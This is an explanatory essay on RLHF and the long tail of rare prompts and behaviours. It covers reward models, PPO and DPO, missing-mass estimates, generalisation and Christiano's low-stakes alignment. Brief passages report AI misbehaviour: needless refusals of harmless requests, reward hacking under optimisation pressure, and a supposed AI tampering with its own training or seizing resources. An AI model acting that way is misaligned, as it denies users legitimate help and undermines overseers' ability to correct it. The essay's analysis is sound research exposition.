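# The long tail of rare prompts and behaviours in RLHF, and whether collecting data from deployed models reduces it

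## How RLHF gathers its data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers of language models such as ChatGPT and Claude apply it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text plausibly but often fails to answer questions or follow instructions. To correct this, people compare several responses to the same request, and training then makes responses like the preferred ones more probable. The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the form now in use. RLHF is appealing because most people can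 recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one, and far more easily than they can write a formula for one.

People can judge only a limited number of answers, but users send a released model an enormous variety of requests, or prompts. Many kinds of prompt are individually rare but together make up a large share of use. Researchers call this a long tail. Behaviour has a long tail too, since a model may give some bad response once in ten thousand tries, perhaps to an ordinary prompt. The data a developer collects before release covers only a small sample of these prompts and behaviours. An obvious remedy is to keep collecting data from users after release. Whether this works depends on what the developer collects and from whom.

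### One prompt through the three steps

Casper and colleagues divide RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy, which is the language model treated as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3, is still the best-documented case. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), lists some invented sample prompts modelled on real requests. In one, the user pastes in the manual for a trash compactor and asks for four questions that someone might have after reading it.

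**Collecting judgements.** OpenAI had already fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that hired labellers wrote, so the model could make a fair attempt at such a request. For each prompt, the model generates four to nine responses, and a labeller ranks them. Suppose it generates four. Response A asks sensible questions, such as how to free a jammed ram. Response B asks four questions that the manual already answers, response C stops after three questions, and response D is about dishwashers. The ranking A, B, C, D gives six pairwise comparisons (A beats B, A beats C, and so on). A ranking of nine responses gives 36.

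**Fitting the reward model.** The reward model is a second network, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Training it requires some link between scores and human choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

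Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost. Ouyang and colleagues then choose the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $K$ is the number of responses ranked per prompt and $D$ is the dataset of comparisons. Say the reward model currently gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model puts the probability that the labeller prefers A at about 0.73, and this pair contributes 0.31 to the average. With the two scores swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the contribution rises to 1.31. Training pushes hardest on the pairs that the reward model has the wrong way round.

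The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. OpenAI shifted them so that the answers labellers wrote themselves averaged zero. More importantly, the loss averages only over the comparisons in $D$, so they are the reward model's only source of information about human preferences. Six of those comparisons are for the trash compactor. For a prompt unlike anything in $D$, the model still outputs a score, but that score is an extrapolation.

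**Optimising the policy.** Now the trash compactor prompt comes up again with no labeller present. The policy generates a new response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised model it started from. The subtracted term is a penalty for drifting. If the policy now produces some response with 20 times the probability it had under the supervised model, the penalty on that response is $\beta \log 20$, or about $3\beta$. Without a brake of this kind the policy can wander off to responses that score highly and that no labeller would like, which is a form of reward hacking. (InstructGPT's full objective also mixes in some pretraining text, to limit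 losses on standard benchmarks.)

Many later pipelines drop the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the comparisons, using a loss of the same form as the reward model's but with $\beta \log \big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ in place of the score, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference copy of the model. Each comparison still consists of a prompt, two responses and a judgement of which response is better.

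### Prompts, responses and judgements

Each comparison in the dataset combines three separate draws. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes them as a prompt from a distribution $d_0$, two responses from two policies (the models that answer), and a verdict from a "preference oracle", its term for whoever or whatever compares the responses. A developer can update one of these sources without changing the others.

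Judgements are the easiest part of the data to collect again on their own. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared the judgements of Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers on about 320 existing comparisons. The two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, so new judgements on the same prompts and responses would have made a noticeably different dataset.

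The clearest example for responses is a Meta experiment. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for 1,500 steps, with an existing reward model as the judge. They used the same 1,000 prompts throughout but varied how often the copy of the model that generated the responses received the latest weights: after every training step, after every 5 or 10 steps, or never. The responses always came from the current policy in the first case, and from the model as it stood before training in the last.

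New prompts can also enter training without new human judgement. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's policy optimisation step and scored the responses with the reward model alone.

This split lets us define precisely three terms that people often confuse. With a *fixed dataset*, the developer collects all prompts, responses and judgements before training starts. In *online RLHF*, new responses from the current policy are judged during training, wherever the prompts come from. *Deployment-based collection* means gathering prompts, conversations or feedback from real users of a released model to train that model or its successor.

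A developer can therefore use either online RLHF or deployment-based collection without the other. In the Meta experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model online on a fixed set of a thousand prompts from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. The prompts came from a deployed product, but none came from users of the model being trained.

The word "online" also doesn't specify whether people or a reward model judge the responses. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, describes a loop in which people annotate the updated policy's outputs and the developer retrains the reward model on their judgements. Dong and colleagues wanted a recipe for open-source groups that cannot afford this, so they replaced the human annotators with a reward model. A frozen reward model can rank any number of new responses, but its rankings are based only on older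 human comparisons, and producing them does not improve it.

Online RLHF does not by itself reach new kinds of prompt. Dong and colleagues draw their prompts from an "unknown but fixed distribution", $d_0$. They took 60,000 prompts from a pool of six public collections and used 20,000 in each of three rounds. Each round therefore brought prompts that the policy had not yet trained on, but the pool was fixed before the first round. They motivate online training by correctly pointing out that a finite dataset cannot cover all combinations of prompt and response, but their method explores only responses. It samples several responses to each prompt at different degrees of randomness and pairs the best with the worst. Their theoretical guarantee also concerns average performance over $d_0$, so a kind of prompt that makes up one millionth of $d_0$ has one millionth of the weight in that average,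 however many rounds are run.

Repeated sampling from the current policy can turn up a rare behaviour on a familiar prompt, given enough samples and a judge who recognises it. Sampling responses doesn't produce new prompts, however, so rare prompts have to come from outside the RLHF loop.

### Two systems from 2022

OpenAI got InstructGPT's prompts largely from its customers, but labellers had to write the first batch. Users of the original GPT-3 seldom wrote instructions because the model did not follow them well. OpenAI trained an early model on the labellers' prompts and deployed it in January 2021, according to its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). Customers then began sending that model instructions through the Playground, a web page for trying out models.

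| Training step | Prompts written by labellers | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Policy optimisation | 0 | 31,144 |

Customers supplied 11% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 80% of those for the reward model and all of those for policy optimisation. The prompts collected from deployment are early evidence that this method finds kinds of requests that other sources miss. Classification and question answering, which are common in academic datasets, made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%.

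Ouyang and colleagues removed customer prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and took at most about 200 from any one customer. Both rules probably raised the share of less common requests, because they reduced the number of repeated templates and prompts from heavy users. But OpenAI also narrowed the sample by leaving out all traffic from customers' finished products, where consent was harder to get. About 96% of the prompts were in English. The prompts for policy optimisation averaged six per customer, which implies that they came from only about 5,000 customers.

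About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote the demonstrations and ranked the responses, so the judgements did not come from users. The contractors had to guess what each user wanted, and were instructed to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller's reading may differ from what the user meant. Most of the responses came from the supervised models, and some came from policies already trained with PPO. InstructGPT therefore used prompts from deployment, but its data collection was only slightly online.

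For Anthropic's assistant from the same year, Bai and colleagues hired crowdworkers, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to hold open-ended conversations with the model. At each turn the worker wrote a message, saw two responses and chose one, so the same person supplied both the prompt and the judgement. Some workers asked for help and picked the more helpful response. Others tried to provoke harmful output, which is called red-teaming, and picked the more harmful response.

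The data came in three tranches. The base tranche, collected with an early model, held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. The second added 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 red-teaming comparisons, collected with a model that generated several responses (usually 16) and showed the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues call the third tranche "online". For about five weeks, they trained new reward models and policies roughly every week, had crowdworkers use the new policies, and added the resulting comparisons to the data. They did this because reward models become unreliable at high scores, where they have few training examples, and better policies produce more high-scoring responses. This tranche held 22,000 helpfulness comparisons but none from red-teaming, so the data on harmful requests was not updated weekly.

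Bai and colleagues use "deploying" to mean releasing these models to the crowdworkers' interface, not to the public. Workers wrote new messages every week, so the loop renewed prompts as well as responses and judgements, but the messages came from a small group of people doing a paid task. Early in the project, about 20 workers had produced some 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues discouraged repetition, and suspect that experienced workers drifted towards more esoteric conversations as a result. That adds variety, but there is no reason to expect it to match the variety that users bring. The policy optimisation step used 137,000 prompts from the comparison data and another 369,000 that a language model wrote in imitation of human ones.

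### How developers mix the sources now

Developers have since added AI judges and direct signals from users, but they disclose little about the proportions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes supervised training on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", followed by reinforcement learning on many reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to these signals, so users supplied judgements as well as prompts.

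Anthropic draws on a similar range of sources. Claude 4's training data included material from paid contractors, data from users who had opted in and data Anthropic generated internally, according to the company's account quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. The share from users may have grown since, because from September 2025 Anthropic could train on conversations unless the user had switched the setting off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). For the more recent Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic mentions data from feedback and bug reports, along with data that users have explicitly permitted it to use.

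Paid human work continues alongside this. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes contracts under which a vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks, ideally on responses from the developer's current models. Lambert adds that much of the human effort now goes into writing prompts. Many applications also ask users to choose between two responses. Some products use those choices for training, and others only for evaluation. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the latest models' preference data comes from humans and how much from AI.

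## Why a fixed dataset misses rare cases

A dataset is a sample, so it leaves some cases out, whatever mix of contractors, customers and AI judges produced it. Simple probability gives a rough estimate of how much is missing. It is harder to judge whether the omissions matter, because that depends on how well a model trained on common requests handles uncommon ones.

### Rare prompts and rare behaviours

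If we sort the prompts users might send into kinds, and a random prompt belongs to kind $i$ with probability $p_i$, then a sample of $n$ prompts contains $np_i$ prompts of that kind on average. The tail for a sample of this size consists of the kinds with $p_i < 1/n$, each of which appears less than once on average. The tail is long if these kinds together account for a large share of the probability. Whether a kind is in the tail therefore depends on the sample size. A kind that makes up 1 in 100,000 prompts is in the tail of a 50,000-prompt dataset, but a company that logs a billion prompts will have about 10,000 examples of it.

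A rare prompt might be a request, in Faroese, for a notice to the co-owners of a boathouse. A rare behaviour can occur on a prompt that thousands of people send every day: someone asks for a cake recipe in grams, and once in 50,000 tries the model gets the flour wrong by a factor of ten. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. If $e_i$ is the average elicitation probability of some failure on prompts of kind $i$, the failure's prevalence is

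$$\sum_i p_i\, e_i$$

A failure prevalence of 1 in 100,000 could mean that the model always fails on a kind of prompt that makes up 1 in 100,000 prompts, or that it fails on any prompt once in 100,000 tries. Users run into the failure equally often either way. But if a fixed dataset lacks the rare kind of prompt, repeatedly sampling responses to the prompts it does contain can expose only the second kind of failure.

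Both problems differ from distribution shift, in which the frequencies $p_i$ themselves change. When a tax office replaces a form, questions about the new form go from nonexistent to common within days, and an older dataset has none. A dataset can also have the wrong frequencies from the start because contractors wrote the prompts. The long tail would remain a problem even if the sample came from the right distribution. Jones and colleagues isolate this problem by assuming that test queries and later queries have the same distribution and differ only in number. Test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

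### How much a sample leaves out

The chance that a sample of $n$ prompts contains at least one case of probability $p$ is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a failure has a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the chance that a sample of 50,000 prompts contains no case of it is $(1-p)^n$, which is about $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61. The failure therefore has about a 39% chance of appearing in the sample. Raising that to 95% takes about 300,000 prompts. That larger sample would contain three cases on average, which someone would still have to notice.

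The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when reviewers check $n$ responses and find no failures. If the true failure rate were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that probability to 0.05 gives $p \approx 3/n$, a 95% upper confidence limit known as the rule of three. For 50,000 responses, the limit is 6 in 100,000, so a product with ten million conversations a day could still have 600 failures a day.

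These formulas deal with one failure at a time. The total probability of all the kinds of prompt that a sample doesn't contain is its missing mass, with expected value

$$\mathbb{E}[U_n] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

Each term is the weight of a kind multiplied by the chance that the sample lacks it. Very common kinds contribute almost nothing, because the sample nearly always contains them. Extremely rare kinds each contribute little, but there may be a great many of them.

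Under Zipf's law, frequency is proportional to 1/rank, so the tenth most common item is a tenth as frequent as the most common. The law roughly describes word frequencies in a language, but applying it to prompts is only an assumption. If there were a million kinds of prompt, the most common would make up 7% of use and the thousandth most common about 1 in 14,400 prompts. A sample of 50,000 prompts, 1.5 times as many as OpenAI used for InstructGPT's reward model, would contain only about 21,000 of the million kinds, and about 17,700 of those just once. The kinds missing from the sample would make up about 35% of use. Each tenfold increase in data would cut that share by around 15 percentage points, to 20% with 500,000 prompts and 6% with 5 million.

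*The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) proves upper limits on the expected missing mass that hold whatever the frequencies are. With a million kinds and 5 million samples, the limit is about 7.4%, so the 1/rank example is close to the worst case. With infinitely many kinds, there is no such guarantee, and the missing mass can shrink arbitrarily slowly as the sample grows.

A developer doesn't know the $p_i$, but can estimate the missing mass without them. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out while breaking Enigma ciphers, is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by $n$. A kind that appears once could easily have been missed, so many such kinds suggest that many others were missed. In the example, 17,700 divided by 50,000 gives the 35% again. On average the estimate is too high by at most $1/n$, according to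 Berend and Kontorovich. However, *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that no estimator of the missing mass is reliable in relative terms for every possible distribution.

In practice, the bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a kind. The estimate is close to 100% if every distinct string is its own kind, because nearly every long prompt then occurs only once, and zero if the only kinds are "coding", "writing" and "other". For training, the sensible definition is that two prompts are the same kind if a model that learns the right behaviour on one also shows it on the other. The length of the tail then depends on both what users send and how well the model generalises.

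### What happens off the data

The reward model has to extrapolate on prompts that the comparisons don't cover, and policy optimisation pushes towards high scores whether or not they are accurate.

If a reward model scores 16 equally good responses with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring response will look about 1.8 points better than it is, on average. With a standard deviation of 0.2, as might be the case for a kind of prompt with plenty of comparisons, the overestimate falls to 0.35. Choosing the highest score favours responses whose errors raise their scores, and these errors are larger where data is sparse. This is why Casper and colleagues warn that the reward model tends to be inaccurate off-distribution, "precisely where the policy will learn to go". Fresh human judgements of the policy's new responses can correct this, but only for the prompts in use.

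The damage is hard to see during training. Lambert describes over-optimisation as the measured reward continuing to rise while the model's real usefulness rises and then falls. In one of Anthropic's 2022 experiments, researchers split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained the policy against one reward model and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. Over-optimisation happens on common prompts too, because the comparisons never fully determine the score. This kind of check doesn't help with rare prompts, because both halves come from the same dataset and lack the same kinds of prompt.

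*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) gives an error bound with separate terms for these sources of error. One term covers the limited sample of prompts and responses. Another covers "reward shift", which arises because the reward model learned from responses by earlier or different policies. A third covers approximations in the KL penalty for drifting from the reference policy. Sampling more responses during policy optimisation reduces sampling error but does not update an out-of-date reward model.

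NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) report, on a family of reasoning models, describes how prompts unlike those in the reward model's data often made RLHF unstable or caused training to collapse. A reward model with 72 billion parameters was more robust to such prompts than smaller ones. NVIDIA still drew its RLHF prompts only from the reward model's preference data and left out mathematics and competitive programming, which it trained separately with automatic checkers. That was a reasonable engineering decision, but it means this stage of training deliberately excludes unfamiliar prompts, because the reward signal can't be trusted on them.

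Standard tests of reward models may not reveal errors that matter during training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes an experiment with reward models that either came from a different base model than the policy or were trained on out-of-distribution prompts. These reward models did well on the benchmark and at picking the best of several responses from an unchanged model, but PPO training with them gave weaker results. PPO changes the policy, which can then produce responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

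Needless refusals are a familiar symptom of missing rare cases. Lambert recalls that in 2023 Claude 2.1 declined to explain how to kill all the Python processes on a server, apparently because of the word "kill". The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) links over-refusal of obscure but harmless requests to heavy instruction tuning, and describes reward-model data as strongly biased towards common cases. Lambert is more cautious about the cause, because system prompts and developers' guidelines on what to refuse contributed too. Such refusals have become less common as developers adjusted both.

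### Don't models generalise?

One objection is that a dataset doesn't need to include every rare case. A language model can do sums and write letters of complaint that weren't in its training data. Pretraining has covered a vast range of text, so RLHF may only need to teach a general preference for helpful, honest answers, which the model then applies to rare cases like the Faroese boathouse. If so, training on a few thousand kinds of prompt might be enough to cover a million.

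This is a strong objection. The table gives the expected missing mass under the same 1/rank pattern, for different numbers of kinds.

| Prompts sampled | 50,000 kinds | 1 million kinds | 100 million kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 17% | 35% | 52% |
| 500,000 | 2.4% | 20% | 40% |
| 5 million | under 0.001% | 6% | 28% |

A large fixed dataset practically solves the problem if there are 50,000 effective kinds, but if there are 100 million, even 5 million prompts leave more than a quarter of use uncovered. Much of the disagreement about how serious the long tail is is about which column is closest to the truth, which nobody has measured.

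Theory suggests that a model should generalise to new cases when they follow patterns it can learn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) contrasts spelling, which follows such patterns, with birthdays, which don't. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help a model predict the next person's. For facts like these, the paper uses the Good–Turing estimate to derive a lower limit on a pretrained model's error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model's probabilities are reasonably well calibrated and that it doesn't answer "I don't know", though later training can encourage it to. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) calls facts that follow from rules "systematic" and those that a model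 has to learn from observation "arbitrary".

Good behaviour on a rare prompt usually has both systematic and arbitrary parts. In the boathouse notice, courtesy and clear layout are systematic. Whether to name the person who hasn't paid depends on local custom, which is arbitrary, and a reward model trained on English comparisons cannot infer that custom.

Feldman (2019) proposed the best-known theory of learning from long-tailed data in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, to explain why image classifiers fit even the odd and mislabelled examples in their training sets. Feldman models each class as a mixture of subpopulations with very unequal frequencies. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. The key assumption is that a learning algorithm may not predict well on a subpopulation until the data includes at least one example of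 it, after which accuracy on the whole subpopulation improves.

Consider an example that is the only one of its kind in a dataset of $n$. It may come from a subpopulation with a frequency of around $1/n$, in which case fitting it pays off on future cases. Or it may be a freak that will never recur. The data cannot distinguish these possibilities, so the algorithm does best to fit all such examples. Feldman proves that the expected error satisfies

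$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of one-off examples not fitted}]$$

where $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a kind that appears exactly once. With 50,000 kinds under the 1/rank pattern and 50,000 samples, $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, and about 17% of the samples are one-offs. Good–Turing then puts the missing mass at about 17% too, as in the table. If there are ten equally common labels, even the best algorithm can only guess on that 17%, and errs on about 15% of all cases. An algorithm that fails to fit the one-off examples errs on about 7% more.

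This is partly encouraging for RLHF, because a single example of a rare kind can help a lot. But where no example exists and no pattern carries over from elsewhere, the algorithm's output is a guess. Feldman doesn't show how often this happens, but assumes it does for a significant fraction of kinds. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found supporting evidence in images. When they removed memorised examples from the training data, accuracy fell, in some cases on particular test images that looked much like the ones removed.

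Human preferences fit the theory less well than image labels do. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* lists a low rate of wrong labels among its assumptions, but Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. If both groups make independent mistakes at the same rate, each judgement is right about 75% of the time. In Feldman's extension to noisy labels, fitting a one-off example is then about half as valuable as it would be with perfect labels. A developer would therefore want several judgements on each rare case, which makes covering the tail more expensive.

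Direct tests of reward models give mixed results. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a reward model was 72.3% accurate on familiar prompts and responses. Translating the prompts into other languages lowered its accuracy only to 70.3%, while replacing some words in the responses with random ones lowered it to 65.7%. The reward model passed the translation test, but this is a fairly easy test of generalisation to new prompts because translation keeps the meaning of the request.

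*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) sets a harder test. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then four versions of the prompt, each suited to one response. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a terse, formal answer, while a safety workshop for teenagers needs a chattier one. The best of 24 reward models scored the suitable response higher in 70% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It ranked the suitable response above all three others 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Although none of these requests is unusual, the models had trouble adjusting their scores to what the prompt asked for, which matters particularly for unusual requests.

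How well a reward model generalises also depends on the test. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) compares ten reward models on cases chosen because the models disagreed about them. Their agreement with a reference judge ranged from 25% to 92%. These figures don't measure overall accuracy, because the selection leaves out easy cases. Even so, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last in this comparison but is second in Zhou and Li's main table. Generalisation also depends on the reward model's design. *GRAM* (2025) reports that reward models that generate a judgement as text did better on unfamiliar data, while those that output a score directly did better on familiar data.

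None of these experiments sorts prompts by how often users send them, so they don't measure performance on rare prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that a reward model can have high accuracy on held-out comparisons and still fail systematically on a subgroup of prompts. For example, if one kind of prompt makes up 0.5% of the test set, getting every comparison of that kind wrong lowers the model's overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

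The objection therefore holds for much of the tail, and the raw count of unseen kinds overstates the problem. But a developer can't know which unseen kinds the model will handle badly until someone looks at examples of them.

### What a developer can do before release

Casper and colleagues say the ideal sample for collecting feedback would resemble the prompts and responses of deployment, but with extra examples that are difficult for the reward model. In practice the data comes from whatever conversations people happen to have, which may not match any particular distribution. They consider this problem tractable, but they class the trade-off between cost and quality as fundamental, meaning that no improvement within RLHF can remove it. They give the example of long conversations, which take longer to judge. A fixed budget therefore buys either fewer judgements or less coverage of long conversations,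 and the model ends up less well aligned in long conversations.

A developer can include a rare, difficult kind of prompt at a hundred times its natural frequency only if they already know that it exists.

**Active learning** makes better use of a limited labelling budget. The developer starts with a large pool of unlabelled prompts and has people label the comparisons that should teach the model most, often those where its predictions are least certain. In the million-kind example, a random 50,000 prompts left 35% of the mass uncovered. A perfect selection method that took its 50,000 from a pool of 5 million, never labelled the same kind twice and started with the most common would still leave 21% uncovered. That gain is worthwhile, but real methods won't achieve all of it. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, report that their algorithms need fewer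 labels than existing ones on real preference data. However, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title after comparing one form of active selection with random choice at equal budgets. Casper and colleagues add that measures of a network's uncertainty can be unreliable. If a reward model is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar prompt, selecting by uncertainty will miss that prompt.

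Synthetic prompts can enlarge the prompt pool. For Nemotron-Cascade's supervised training, the developers used another model, DeepSeek-R1, to write "rarer questions" based on existing science prompts. This is inexpensive and can fill gaps around known topics. But the questions a model generates as rare depend on its own training, and common sampling settings discard its least probable words, which shortens the tail further. Synthetic prompts can also be of poor quality. The same team found a synthetic set of 56,000 instruction-following prompts so noisy that it kept only 40,000. To add variety, it then built 60,000 more from user prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations gathered by others.

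Written principles avoid the need to list cases. A developer can write a rule, such as not revealing a private person's home address, and have an AI model judge responses by it. The rule then applies across topics and languages, including to kinds of prompt that nobody foresaw. This suits rare cases that follow a general pattern. It helps less where the right answer depends on a local fact or custom, or where two principles conflict unexpectedly. The method is also limited by how well the AI judge generalises, because it has to interpret the rule on unfamiliar prompts.

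**Adversarial prompts** come from people or programs that search for failures on purpose. Searching can uncover failures in an afternoon that random sampling would miss for months, so it is the natural method for finding rare behaviours with serious consequences. Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find failures too contrived to occur in use, and may miss real ones because it covered the wrong prompts. A list of successful attacks is therefore little help in estimating how common failures are.

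Jones and colleagues developed a way to estimate rare risks before release. They measure how likely each query in a small test set is to elicit a given behaviour, then use the ten highest probabilities to extrapolate to the highest that a much larger number of queries would produce. They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, their estimate of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. They found that the total risk can be high even when no single query works reliably, because small probabilities add up over many attempts. A developer can use the method to anticipate a failure that no test has yet produced, provided they know which behaviour to measure. The test queries must also have the same distribution as the later ones, so Jones and colleagues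 suggest drawing them from records of past use or a small beta test.

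## The argument for learning from deployment, and the cost of failing first

The methods available before release all require some idea of where to look, whereas a released model receives cases that nobody had to think of. The argument that learning from these cases deals with the long tail has five premises:

1. Rare cases appear in user traffic.
2. Someone, or some automatic system, notices them.
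3. Whoever labels them does so correctly.
4. Training on them corrects the model.
5. The failures that happen before the correction are tolerable.

If a rare case never appears in traffic, the released model is no better prepared for it than one trained on a fixed dataset. If the case appears but nobody notices, the failure repeats at the same rate for as long as the model is in service, and the developer may take the lack of reports as a sign that the model is working well. If the case is labelled wrongly, training strengthens the failure, which is worse than having no label. And if training doesn't correct the model, perhaps because it learns to handle one wording of the request rather than all requests of that kind, the developer wrongly believes the failure is fixed.

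The process corrects a rare failure only if all four of these conditions hold. If each held for 80% of rare failures, independently of the others, the process would correct 41% of them. Even if collection, detection, labelling and training all worked perfectly, the procedure could still be a bad idea if the first failure did irreversible harm.

### Christiano's low-stakes setting

The clearest theoretical version of the argument is Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). Christiano wanted to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from that of making a model robust in new situations. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

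In that setting, the developer doesn't have to anticipate tricky decisions, because it can train on them as they arise. When users start sending something new, the model may handle it badly for a while, but retraining adapts it, and the mistakes made in the meantime do little total harm. The condition is more demanding than it may sound, because it requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from people. Either would prevent further correction.

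Formally, the model receives inputs $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and gives outputs $y_1,\dots,y_T$, one for each of $T$ decisions. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the model outputs $y$ at step $t$ and makes aligned decisions, the ones people would want from it, at every later step. Two constants describe the setting:

- $\rho$ is an upper limit on the difference in $U_t$ between any two outputs, so it is the most that a single decision can cost.
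- $k$ is the latency. The developer has time to train on all the data up to step $t$ before the model makes decision $t+k$.

The goal is for the model's total utility to fall short of an aligned model's by no more than

$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

which means at most some constant times $\rho k\sqrt{T}$. Because $U_t$ includes all later consequences, $\rho$ covers more than immediate damage. An output that let the model tamper with its own training would be very costly on this measure even if nothing visible happened that day.

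The reason for defining $U_t$ this way is that the costs of separate decisions then add up neatly. Suppose that aligned decisions throughout would be worth 100. The model's first decision costs 2, so aligned decisions from then on would bring the total to 98. Its second decision is as good as the aligned one, and its third costs 1, which leaves 97. The overall shortfall of 3 is the sum of the shortfalls at each step:

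$$U_1(y^*_1) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)\big]$$

where $y^*_t$ is the aligned model's output. The developer therefore only has to bring the model close to the aligned one on the decisions it currently faces. Researchers in online learning, the theory of algorithms that learn while making decisions, call this running total *regret*, and they have standard methods for limiting it.

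One such method is gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each decision in whatever direction would have reduced its loss. A very small step size $\eta$ makes the model slow to correct mistakes, which adds regret proportional to $1/\eta$. A large one makes it change too much after each new example, which adds regret proportional to $\eta T$. The sum of these two terms is smallest at $\eta = 1/\sqrt{T}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{T}$. Total regret therefore keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of decisions. The average gap per decision is at most about $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, so making four times as many decisions halves this bound.

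### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof of the $\sqrt{T}$ limit requires a convex loss, one shaped like a bowl when plotted against the model's parameters. In a bowl, if a better model exists, the downhill direction from the current one leads at least partly towards it. Large mistakes therefore keep moving the parameters closer to the better model, so the model can't keep making them indefinitely. But a neural network's loss has hollows and ridges, so the downhill direction may lead away from the better model.

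Christiano acknowledges this gap and still expects something like the bound to hold. If gradient descent can't find the best parameters, that limits unaligned models too, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. A satisfactory alignment method also needs an explanation of why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one. Christiano knew of no experiments that contradicted the theory, and was prepared to change position if some did. This expectation is reasonable, but it falls far short of guaranteeing how a model will behave on any particular rare prompt.

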